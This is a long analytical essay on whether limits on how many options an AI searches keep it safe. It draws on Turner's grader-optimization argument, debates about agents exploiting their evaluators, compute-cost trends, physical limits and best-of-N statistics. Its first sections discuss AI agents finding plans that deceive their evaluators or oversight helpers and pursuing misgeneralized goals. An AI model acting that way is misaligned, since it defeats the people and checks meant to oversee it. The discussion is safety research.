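Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, thinks that people who call the limit temporary and people who call it lasting are both wrong to focus on how many options a system can examine. In Turner's view, a competent agent considers a few promising plans and has its own reasons to leave most of the others alone. It is not a cut-down version of a machine that compares every possible plan, and a larger computer would not turn it into one. If that is right, the agent's goals keep it away from many extreme plans, and more computing power does not remove that protection.

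### Wanting a good evaluation

In *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) imagine a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She can make the child care about working hard and behaving well, which produces "value-child", or about doing whatever the mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which produces "evaluation-child".

At first, evaluation-child and value-child behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve being near the teacher. So evaluation-child works a little less and spends more time around the gym. After becoming far more intelligent, evaluation-child works out the mother's whole rating procedure. Perhaps she would give a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to a plan to draw strange symbols on a blackboard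 with the head tilted 63 degrees to the left. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because doing so isn't hard work.

Turner and Baker call evaluation-child's motive grader-optimization. A grader-optimizer's main or only aim is to find the plan that an evaluator, or grader, rates highest. An example is someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as the most fun. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator but is not a grader-optimizer.

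Grader-optimization becomes more dangerous as search widens because of the optimizer's curse. Every evaluation contains some error, so the option with the highest score tends to be one that the evaluator has overrated, and comparing more options makes this selection effect stronger. The effect is often harmless. A researcher choosing among three projects may reject the best one because she considered it in a bad mood, but the mistake does little damage. An agent that compares every possible sequence of actions will also find plans that score highly because they fool its evaluator. Although the agent can reject any plan it considers, an extra plan can still make its choice worse, because it won't reject one that fools its evaluator.

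Turner is about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that can withstand an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, reports a similar worry. Many proposals for aligning an AI rely on a second "helper" system to train or check it. FAR AI judged that every proposal it considered carries some risk that the main system will exploit the helper, and that many carry a high risk. It was less worried about an aligned main system that somebody could fool, which is roughly value-child's position.

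The number of options still matters a lot for a grader-optimizer. In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*, Turner (2022) expects little trouble from an agent that picks from a short list of actions based on how much its overseer would approve of each. But if each action can be a three-paragraph description in English, Turner expects a smart agent to find seriously deceptive ones. A bigger search budget therefore makes evaluation-child more dangerous, and Turner's case against counting options applies only to agents that resemble value-child.

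### The reflective argument

Turner's explanation of why value-child would not search widely is in a follow-up essay, *Alignment Allows "Nonrobust" Decision-Influences and Doesn't Require Robust Grading*. It concerns a reflective agent, meaning one that can think about its own thinking. Suppose that such an agent wants to produce diamonds. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent chooses plans according to how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
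2. Deciding how to search for plans is also a choice, so the agent makes it in the same way.
3. The agent knows that its evaluator makes mistakes. It predicts that a very wide search would turn up plans that fool the evaluator, such as simulating a hostile superintelligence that talks the agent into believing the plan is excellent.
4. The agent expects such plans to produce few diamonds in reality.
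5. It therefore spends its time on something more promising, such as better methods of making diamonds.

The agent can avoid deceptive plans without examining them if it foresees that a particular way of searching tends to produce them. Vivek Hebbar, in a comment Turner quotes, illustrates this with an evaluator that approximates the agent's true goal. If the agent uses this evaluator to score the plan "search widely and do whatever scores highest", the plan gets a low score. Evaluation-child would draw the opposite conclusion, because it is looking for plans that fool the evaluator.

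A lot depends on the third step, where the agent must understand its own weaknesses well enough to know which searches to avoid. A correspondent called tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would reduce distractions in class, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen but replied that value-child isn't searching for such errors on purpose. That is a good reason to expect fewer of them, but we can't infer from it how many would remain.

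Turner also sketches how such an agent might plan. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out, but it shows why a small number of options is not reassuring in itself. After 100 rounds, the agent has scored at most 500 changes, but it may have arrived at a plan that it would almost never have proposed at the start.

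Turner imagines Soares objecting that an agent getting smarter looks a lot like it implicitly considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself, for the same reason its designers don't want it to. The imagined Soares replies that the AI now has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts this, but expects the AI to have advantages that people lack.

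Competition might also push developers towards wide search. One objection was that an AI that doesn't at least approximate a search over all plans would lose to one that does. In a reply quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?*, Turner called this backwards. A system that searches everything must also protect its evaluator from the deceptive plans its search turns up, while a system that never looks for those plans avoids both the search and the protection. This is plausible for a search over literally all plans, but less clear for a developer deciding whether to generate ten times as many drafts, who may well get better results on most tasks and see no deceptive drafts.

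### Better proposals need fewer draws

In the same discussion, a commenter who defended Turner's view added the case of an agent whose generator learns to propose plans like those that worked in the past. The agent scores a few of these plans and picks a good one. Most of them will be of a familiar kind, which the evaluator tends to judge accurately. As the generator improves, the agent needs to score fewer plans, so there are fewer chances for an evaluator error to affect the result.

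The defender compared this to choosing pictures with a program that recognizes faces. Some meaningless images would get extremely high scores, and a search over all possible images would find them. But the defender was willing to bet that if someone generated 10,000 images with a model trained to produce realistic faces and kept the five highest-scoring ones, all five would still show faces.

A critic in the discussion agreed with the prediction but pointed out that 10,000 draws amount to only about 13 bits of selection. If it takes *n* bits of selection to get a deceptive image out of the generator, the method is safe only up to slightly fewer than *n* bits. The critic acknowledged that *n* might be so large that this wouldn't matter in practice.

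A simple calculation shows what a better generator can achieve. Let p be the chance that a proposed plan is good enough to use, and let q be the chance that it is a harmful plan that fools the evaluator. A system needs about 1/p draws on average to find a good plan, so:

expected number of deceptive plans among the draws ≈ q/p

Suppose q is one in ten million. If one plan in a million is good enough, the system encounters 0.1 deceptive plans per search on average. If a better generator raises p to one in a hundred, the average falls to 0.00001. More computing power could therefore make a system safer if developers use it to train a better generator and then draw fewer options.

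But training may also raise q. The critic argued that a generator that learns from an evaluator's scores also learns about the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator overvalues blue diamonds, the agent will learn to pursue them, and if it later finds blue paint, it may paint its diamonds. The defender replied that training can reinforce only what the agent encounters. An evaluator may overvalue counterfeit money, but that error can't have shaped the habits of an agent that never made any. This reply works less well for blue diamonds, because the agent could have encountered them many times in training.

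### Needles in a haystack

The critic's main objection was that an agent's planner will look for any plan that scores highly, including plans that do so by mistake. The discussion's title asks whether safety properties must be "adversarially robust", meaning that they hold even when something is trying to break them. The critic thought they must, because the agent's own planner would be breaking them.

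To explain why reflection wouldn't prevent this, the critic invented "Liemonds", fake diamonds that the agent values as if they were real. Because Liemonds are much cheaper to make, the agent can score far higher with them than with real diamonds. The agent considers simulating hostile superintelligences, researching diamonds and researching Liemonds. It rejects the simulation because it sees that this might corrupt its judgement, just as Turner predicts. It then chooses Liemonds. By its own standards it has made no mistake, so it wouldn't discover through reflection that Liemonds don't count.

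The defender asked why the agent would think of Liemonds at all. Its training rewarded thoughts that led to diamonds, so it will study geology or visit jewellers, and these activities don't produce Liemonds by accident. The critic answered that intelligent agents have new ideas. A person who values saving lives may think of freezing people's heads so that a computer can one day simulate their minds, even though everything they had learned about saving lives involved living bodies. The person has this idea because they see a way to save a great many lives, not because they are looking for a flaw in their values.

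The critic compared the search for Liemonds to looking for one of 1,000 needles in a haystack, which optimizers are good at. Restricting the agent's thoughts might remove all but five of the needles, but an optimizer would still search for those five. A blind search would then need about 200 times as many draws to find one. That is less than 8 bits of protection, so doubling the number of draws eight times would offset it.

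The defender argues that the analogy assumes what it is meant to prove, because the agent is looking for diamonds, not needles. The proportion of Liemonds among the plans it considers depends on where it looks, and each success with real diamonds strengthens the habits that lead to more of them. Any agent has to ignore most possible plans to get anything done, so the defender sees no reason to regard doing so as a patch or a way of weakening the optimizer.

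The critic granted that developers could make a system as safe as they liked by restricting it enough, but said it could then do little. The critic also doubted that the plans a limited agent skips to save time would happen to be the harmful ones. This is a serious problem for the bounded-search objection too, because a small budget excludes most harmful plans only by excluding most plans of every kind, and it gives no special protection against a harmful plan that is easy to think of.

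The reflective argument covers mistakes that the agent itself would regret, such as being taken in by a simulated superintelligence, but not differences between the agent's values and ours. Turner thinks such differences are often mild. A parent who likes lattes and a child who likes mochas want different things, but the child isn't searching for plans that exploit the difference. Liemonds are worse because the critic defined them as both easy to make and extremely high-scoring. Whether real goals have counterparts to Liemonds is much the same question as whether edge instantiation is common, and neither side offered evidence on that.

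### A limit set by motives

Turner's view replaces the bounded-search objection more than it supports it, because the limit comes from the agent's goals rather than its computing budget. A limit set by the budget fails once the budget is large enough for the search to reach harmful scores. On Turner's view, the agent decides how much of its budget to use and where, so more computing power need not bring it closer to the plans that would fool it.

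This kind of limit could remain however much computing power grows, but it protects people only from agents that have it. The slogan-writing system from earlier has no view about how widely it should search, so any protection must come from its generator, its evaluator or the company's restraint.

Self-restraint also does not help if the agent's goal is harmful. Turner says that a superintelligent agent that valued paperclips and cared nothing for people would kill us. By Turner's own argument, that agent would avoid fooling itself and would waste little time on useless plans, which would make it better at getting paperclips. It might need to consider only a few options before finding a way to take what it needed.

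Developers would therefore have to give the agent the right values. Turner proposes doing this by taking a model that already knows a lot about the world and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. Turner acknowledges that this leaves open questions. If the people giving the rewards cannot tell Liemonds from diamonds, they may train an agent that wants both.

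## How fast search budgets grow and where growth must stop

If someone spends S dollars on a search and each option costs c dollars, the search budget B is:

B = S / c

In bits of selection, this becomes:

log₂ B = log₂ S − log₂ c

Doubling the spending, S, adds one bit, and so does halving the cost of an option, c. How soon a system could close a gap of 13 bits (as in the slogan example) or 1,000 bits depends on how fast S rises and c falls, and how long either can continue.

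### The falling cost of an option

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question.

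If an option is an answer of fixed quality, the same money buys 13 times as many options each year as it did the year before. Since log₂ 13 is about 3.7, the search budget grows by about 3.7 bits a year. The company in the slogan example could go from 1,024 drafts to ten million in a little over three and a half years without spending any more. If the rate held, gaining 33 bits would take about nine years and gaining 1,000 bits about 270 years.

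But the rate varies a good deal. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but only 7- to 10-fold on games. The cost of reaching a given score also falls fastest when that score is new. Roodman and Bye found that it fell 75-fold a year (6.2 bits) at first and 4.7-fold a year (2.2 bits) two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), rests mainly on data since 2023, so nobody has yet observed the trend over a long period.

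*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for the models' quality. The adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, so they roughly halved each year, which adds only about one bit. Zhu's index follows prices across the market, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score. Someone who wants millions of drafts will probably look for the cheapest adequate model, so the 13-fold figure seems more relevant to search. But both figures depend on benchmarks, and models may have seen the answers to some of them in training. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of this contamination changed the yearly fall in Zhu's index by 0.49 log points.

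Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were using more tokens (the words and parts of words that language models read and write), and this outweighed the fall in the price of each token. If each completed task counts as one option, search budgets had stopped growing for a buyer with a fixed amount to spend. But a reasoning model may try several approaches and abandon most of them before it answers. Some of the extra tokens therefore go toward search within a single task, which the price per task doesn't measure.

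Scoring options costs money too, so cheap generation allows a wide search only if scoring is also cheap. A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, expected the price of open-ended work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it includes retries, checks and a person's approval. Suppose that generating an option costs 30 cents and checking it costs $1. If the cost of generation falls 750-fold, to $0.0004, and the cost of checking stays the same, the total falls from $1.30 to about $1. The same budget then covers only 30% more options, or about 0.4 bits.

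### Growth rates that overlap

Algorithmic efficiency is also growing quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of many models on a single scale and uses it to estimate that efficiency improved about sixfold a year, so developers needed about a sixth as much computation to train a model of the same ability as they had a year earlier.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew faster, by 4.6-fold in a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared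 with $433 million in all of 2023.

| What is growing | Growth per year | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of a given quality per dollar | 13-fold | 3.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | about 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2.0 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |

Many of the same improvements appear in more than one row, so it would be a mistake to add up the last column (equivalent to multiplying the rates together) to get a total of almost 12 bits a year.

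The price of an answer already reflects better chips and algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but only about 3-fold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Multiplying the full price fall by the growth in algorithmic efficiency would therefore count much of the algorithmic progress twice. Other figures also overlap. The chips that Anthropic pays for are part of the total that manufacturers sell, and the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents includes 2.6-fold growth in basic computing capacity.

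Some of the rates also measure different things. Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a given ability, which isn't the same as a reduction in the cost of running the model. A developer can use a more efficient training method to make a small model that produces more options per dollar, or to make a more capable model that costs as much to run as the old one. In the second case, the generator improves but the number of options per dollar stays the same.

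Algorithms and hardware also depend on each other. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of how much computation developers saved by replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, on which most current language models are based. At about 10¹⁵ training operations, the switch was equivalent to having about 6 times as much computation. The gain was 28 times at 10¹⁷ operations and about 91 times at the larger scale of the original 2017 Transformer. Developers would have missed much of this gain if computing power had not grown.

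Finding better algorithms takes computing power too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute while labour stays the same speeds up software progress by about 37%. A forecast that assumes algorithms will keep improving at the same rate after compute growth slows is therefore probably too high.

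In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an older model from another developer, took about 5 × 10²⁶. In a discussion of Kaplan's figures under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one reader pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶, since the claim covers only "most" models.

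A system can improve without more of the basic training in predicting text. Radar Digital reported that three older Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at prediction after that first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Such training can make each option better without changing how many options a dollar buys, so the number of options is a poor measure of what a system can find.

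The budget equation does allow the growth in spending to be multiplied by the fall in the cost of an option. If spending grew fourfold and the cost fell 13-fold each year, the budget would grow 52-fold a year, a gain of 5.7 bits. But this figure would be right only if all of Anthropic's spending went on search, and some of it pays for training and research. The share that goes on search can change quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth could continue only until coding agents took up most of the available computing power.

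A company's total spending also pays for many separate searches. If a million customers each choose from 1,024 drafts, each search applies 10 bits, and together they are not equivalent to one search of 30 bits. The total still matters for safety, because an outcome that is very unlikely in any one search can happen often if enough people run similar searches. In the slogan example, where one draft in ten million makes a dangerous claim, about 100 of the million searches would include such a draft.

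### Money, power and chips

Spending cannot keep growing at its current rate for long. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, according to You's figures. If that spending continued to quadruple every year, it would exceed the world economy's annual output of more than $110 trillion within six years. Even spending that entire output on compute would add less than 12 bits to what $40 billion buys.

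The large cloud companies already spend much more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that their capital spending for 2026 was nearly $700 billion and that they were still not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Each unit of computing is getting much cheaper, but people are using so much more of it that total spending keeps rising, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. S may therefore rise partly because c is falling, so growth in spending could slow if costs stopped falling.

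An AI data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The whole $700 billion would pay for about 18 such sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find other investors to keep expanding at the same rate. But in August, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a test case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

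Electricity may be harder to obtain. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 415 in 2024, with AI as the most important driver of the growth. Slow grid connections can delay new sites, as can shortages of power equipment, memory or chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit.

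Using 945 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing about 108 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need more than 108 gigawatts after seven years.

Each year, the performance of those supercomputers grew 2.5-fold and their power use doubled, so performance per unit of power rose by about 25% a year, or 0.3 bits. Most of the growth in performance came from using more electricity, so slow grid connections could hold it back considerably unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it did in that period.

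Memory is another constraint, because a model must keep its weights and its current work in fast memory while it runs. Epoch AI estimates that the memory manufacturers will ship through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. If all the agents on leading models worked on a single search, they could examine about 2^25 to 2^27 times as many options as one agent could in the same time, a gain of 25 to 27 bits.

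These constraints slow growth in search budgets but do not set a permanent limit, because utilities can build more power lines and manufacturers can build more factories. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power still tripled in 2025.

### The physical ceiling

Physics sets limits that no amount of investment can remove. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information, by resetting it so that the machine keeps no record of its earlier value, must release at least a certain amount of heat:

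E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, which is roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A gigawatt of power supplies about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules in a year, so the number of bits that it could erase is at most:

3.2 × 10¹⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10³⁷ ≈ 2¹²³

The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over 10 billion years. A civilization that captured all of it could erase about 4 × 10⁶⁴ bits, or 2²¹⁵.

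These numbers would also be the largest possible search budgets if a computer could examine an option by erasing a single bit, but real systems need far more computation per option. A typical language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. Even if each operation erased only one bit, a gigawatt-year would be enough to write, but not score, about 2⁷⁵ such texts.

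Landauer's limit depends on temperature, so a computer at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, could erase about 110 times as many bits as one at room temperature with the same energy. That adds almost 7 bits to the search budget, provided that refrigeration doesn't use up the energy saved.

A more important exception is reversible computing. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle carry out any computation without erasing anything. The computer records its intermediate steps, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards to clear its memory. Nobody has built a practical large computer that works like this, but because one is possible in theory, 2²¹⁵ is not an absolute limit on how many options a machine powered by the Sun could examine.

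Other limits apply even to reversible computers, because they restrict how fast any matter can process information. The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued in 1962 that quantum mechanics and the energy contained in matter together limit this rate. The modern figure is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would process about 10⁹² bits in 4.5 billion years.

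In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a similar limit of about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. To reach it, the computer would have to turn its whole mass into energy for the computation, and it would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. Two years later, Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

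### Listing every text

For comparison, take the option space of all texts that are 1,000 tokens long, which is about 750 English words. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts is:

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2¹⁶⁶⁰⁰

The table shows the greatest length at which a system could examine every possible text. The first row assumes that examining each text costs $0.0004, the price of a science answer from GPT-5.6 Luna. The other rows assume that it takes only one bit erasure, one processed bit or one operation, which is impossibly little.

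| Resources | Options | Bits | Longest texts it could list in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion at $0.0004 per option | 10¹⁴ | 47 | 2 tokens |
| One gigawatt for a year | 10³⁷ | 123 | 7 tokens |
| The Sun's output over 10 billion years | 4 × 10⁶⁴ | 215 | 12 tokens |
| A computer with the Earth's mass at Bremermann's limit for 4.5 billion years | 10⁹² | 306 | 18 tokens |
| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 24 tokens |

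Each extra token multiplies the number of texts by 100,000, so the last column rises slowly. If a budget of 10¹⁴ options grew by 3.7 bits every year, it would reach the universe's 10¹²⁰ operations in about 95 years. Even that budget would not cover every text of 25 tokens. The current rate of growth therefore cannot last a century, but covering every text of 1,000 tokens would take about 4,500 years at that rate.

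A quantum computer could search more options, but still not enough. Grover's algorithm (1996) can find one marked item among N in roughly √N steps. If the whole universe ran it, 10¹²⁰ steps would cover 10²⁴⁰ options, enough to include every text of 48 tokens.

One might object that nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and that no sensible system would examine them. A language model does avoid most of them, because it gives very little probability to nonsense. How well it predicts real text shows roughly how many possibilities remain. Kaplan describes pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, as a measure of a model's ability to compress text. A perplexity of 8 means that on average the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely ones. Over 1,000 tokens, that leaves about:

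8¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰⁰

plausible texts. To bring the number down to the 2³⁹⁹ operations of the observable universe, perplexity would have to fall to about 1.3, and the model would then be close to knowing in advance what every text said. Listing all the plausible texts is therefore out of reach as well.

No system will ever be able to check every option in spaces like these, whatever happens to hardware, algorithms or spending, so the people who call the limit lasting are right about exhaustive search. But a system may already be able to check every option in some problems with few options, such as short texts and small games.

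Small improvements in a generator can matter more than many years of growth in the search budget. Suppose a model's perplexity falls from 8 to about 7.5, which reduces its uncertainty by 0.1 bits per token. For a typical human-written text of 1,000 tokens, the chance that the model produces exactly that text in a single draw rises from about 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2²⁹⁰⁰. Matching that improvement through extra draws would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many, which would require costs to fall 13-fold every year for about 27 years. Even then, the model would almost never produce that text. But a search rarely needs one exact text, and how much extra draws help depends on how many other texts would be equally acceptable.

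## What more draws buy when search is blind

A blind search draws options from a generator, scores them and keeps the best, without using earlier scores to guide later draws. Its gain from more computing power depends mostly on the upper tail of the score distribution. If the tail is thin, a million times as many draws may not even double the best score, whereas with some heavy tails they multiply it by a thousand.

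### How the best score grows

Suppose a system makes n independent draws, each with probability P(X > x) of scoring above x. On average, n × P(X > x) of them score above x, and the best score is usually near the level where that average equals one:

P(X > x) = 1/n

For an exponential distribution with scale s, which is also its average score, the tail is e^(−x/s). Setting this equal to 1/n gives:

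x = s ln n

Each doubling of n therefore adds the same amount, about 0.69s. For a power law with exponent a, in which scores start at 1 and the tail is x^(−a), the result is:

x = n^(1/a)

Here each doubling multiplies the best score, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The tail of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so:

x ≈ √(2 ln n)

| Tail | Best of 10³ | Best of 10⁶ | Best of 10⁹ | Draws needed to score 20 |
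|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 | about 4 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Exponential, s = 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | about 5 × 10⁸ |
| Power law, a = 4 | 5.6 | 32 | 178 | 160,000 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 400 |

The normal values are slightly too high. A more exact formula from the mathematics paper *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives about 3.3, 4.9 and 6.1.

After n draws, doubling the best score takes a total of n⁴ draws if the scores have a normal tail, n² if the tail is exponential and only 4n if it is a power law with exponent 2. For a system that has made a thousand draws, those totals are a trillion, a million and 4,000.

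Suppose harm begins at a score of 20. The last column of the table shows the budget a search typically needs to reach that score. A hobbyist could reach it in an afternoon with the heaviest tail, but with the normal tail, all the energy the Sun will ever give off would not be enough, even if examining each option took only the energy needed to erase one bit.

These are typical results, and a lucky search can beat them. Vivo (2015), in *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables*, calculates how often the best draw is unusually high in the exponential and normal cases. As a rougher rule for any tail, a search with a thousand draws has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the level typical for a million draws.

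### Which tail real scores have

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies a classical theorem that sorts the best of many draws into three patterns, depending on whether the scores have light tails (including the normal and the exponential), heavy tails or a ceiling. Marks out of 100, for example, have a ceiling. If they are spread evenly, the best of a thousand draws is already within about 0.1 of the top, so a larger search can gain almost nothing.

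How quickly a search approaches a ceiling depends on how many options score just below it. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and describe the crowding near the top with a number κ. In their model, the gap between the best of n draws and the top score is typically about:

n^(−κ)

With κ = 0.1, a thousand draws leave a gap of 0.5 and a million leave 0.25. With κ = 0.5, the gaps are 0.03 and 0.001. Hsu and colleagues estimated κ from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found that it varied widely, even though the same language model wrote all the responses. They call a crowded top a "heavy tail", which isn't the same as the power laws in the table.

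The tail also depends on the units. Suppose one program scores slogans by the number of sales they will bring, and another by the logarithm of that number. Both choose the same slogan, because the logarithm does not change the order. But if the logarithm has an exponential tail, the sales themselves have a power-law tail. An evaluator's scores can therefore rise slowly while the consequences grow enormously, so a flat curve of scores is not very reassuring until someone has worked out how the scores relate to the consequences.

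Ranks avoid this problem, but they also hide the size of the gain. If one search makes n draws and another makes m from the same distribution, each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the best. The first search therefore wins with probability:

n / (n + m)

Someone with ten times as many draws as a rival wins 10 times out of 11, whatever the shape of the tail. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) express this in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, and prove that independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in draws. Those 400 points could mean a trivial improvement or, with the heaviest tail in the table, a best score about three times as high.

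### Success within k tries

Often a draw simply works or fails, as when a program passes its tests or doesn't. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that k draws all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% for a thousand draws, 9.5% for 100,000, 63% for a million and 95% for three million. While success is rare, the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of draws, and returns diminish only once success is likely. The same is true when the rare event is a harmful plan that the evaluator rates highest, so doubling the budget of a search that almost never finds such a plan nearly doubles the risk.

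Finding nothing harmful in a small search is weak evidence that a larger search would be safe. If testers examine 10,000 draws and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. If p were that high, a million draws would include about 300 harmful options.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the language models of the time solved a problem within k tries. Each model attempted the same problem up to 10,000 times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The last column below applies the formula assuming that every problem in a set is equally hard.

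| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | nearly 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | nearly 100% |

The gains were large enough that a weaker model, given 250 attempts at each software repair, overtook the best single-attempt system, which had solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also cost less than single ones. Using the same software tools, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the repairs with five attempts per problem for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with single attempts for $51.

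But every result was far below the formula's prediction, and some models gained nothing. None of the eight Pythia models solved any contest problems in 10,000 attempts. The experiment can't show whether their chance of success per attempt was, say, one in a million or one in 10⁵⁰.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct also assumes that someone can identify the correct one. A program's tests do this automatically, but many mathematics problems have no such check. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on one set of mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Final accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best, because majority voting and a learned evaluator often failed to select the correct answers.

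### Why averages improve slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the averages fall so far short of the simple formula. On each problem taken separately, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, just as (1 − p)^k predicts. Across a whole set, failure fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

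average failure ≈ A × k^(−b)

(Strictly, they fitted the negative logarithm of average success, which is close to the failure rate once most problems are solved.) The reason is that p varies between problems and is extremely small for a few of them. After many attempts, the easy problems are all solved, and the few with a tiny p account for nearly all the remaining failures.

A simple case shows the effect. If every problem had p = 0.5, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is:

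∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

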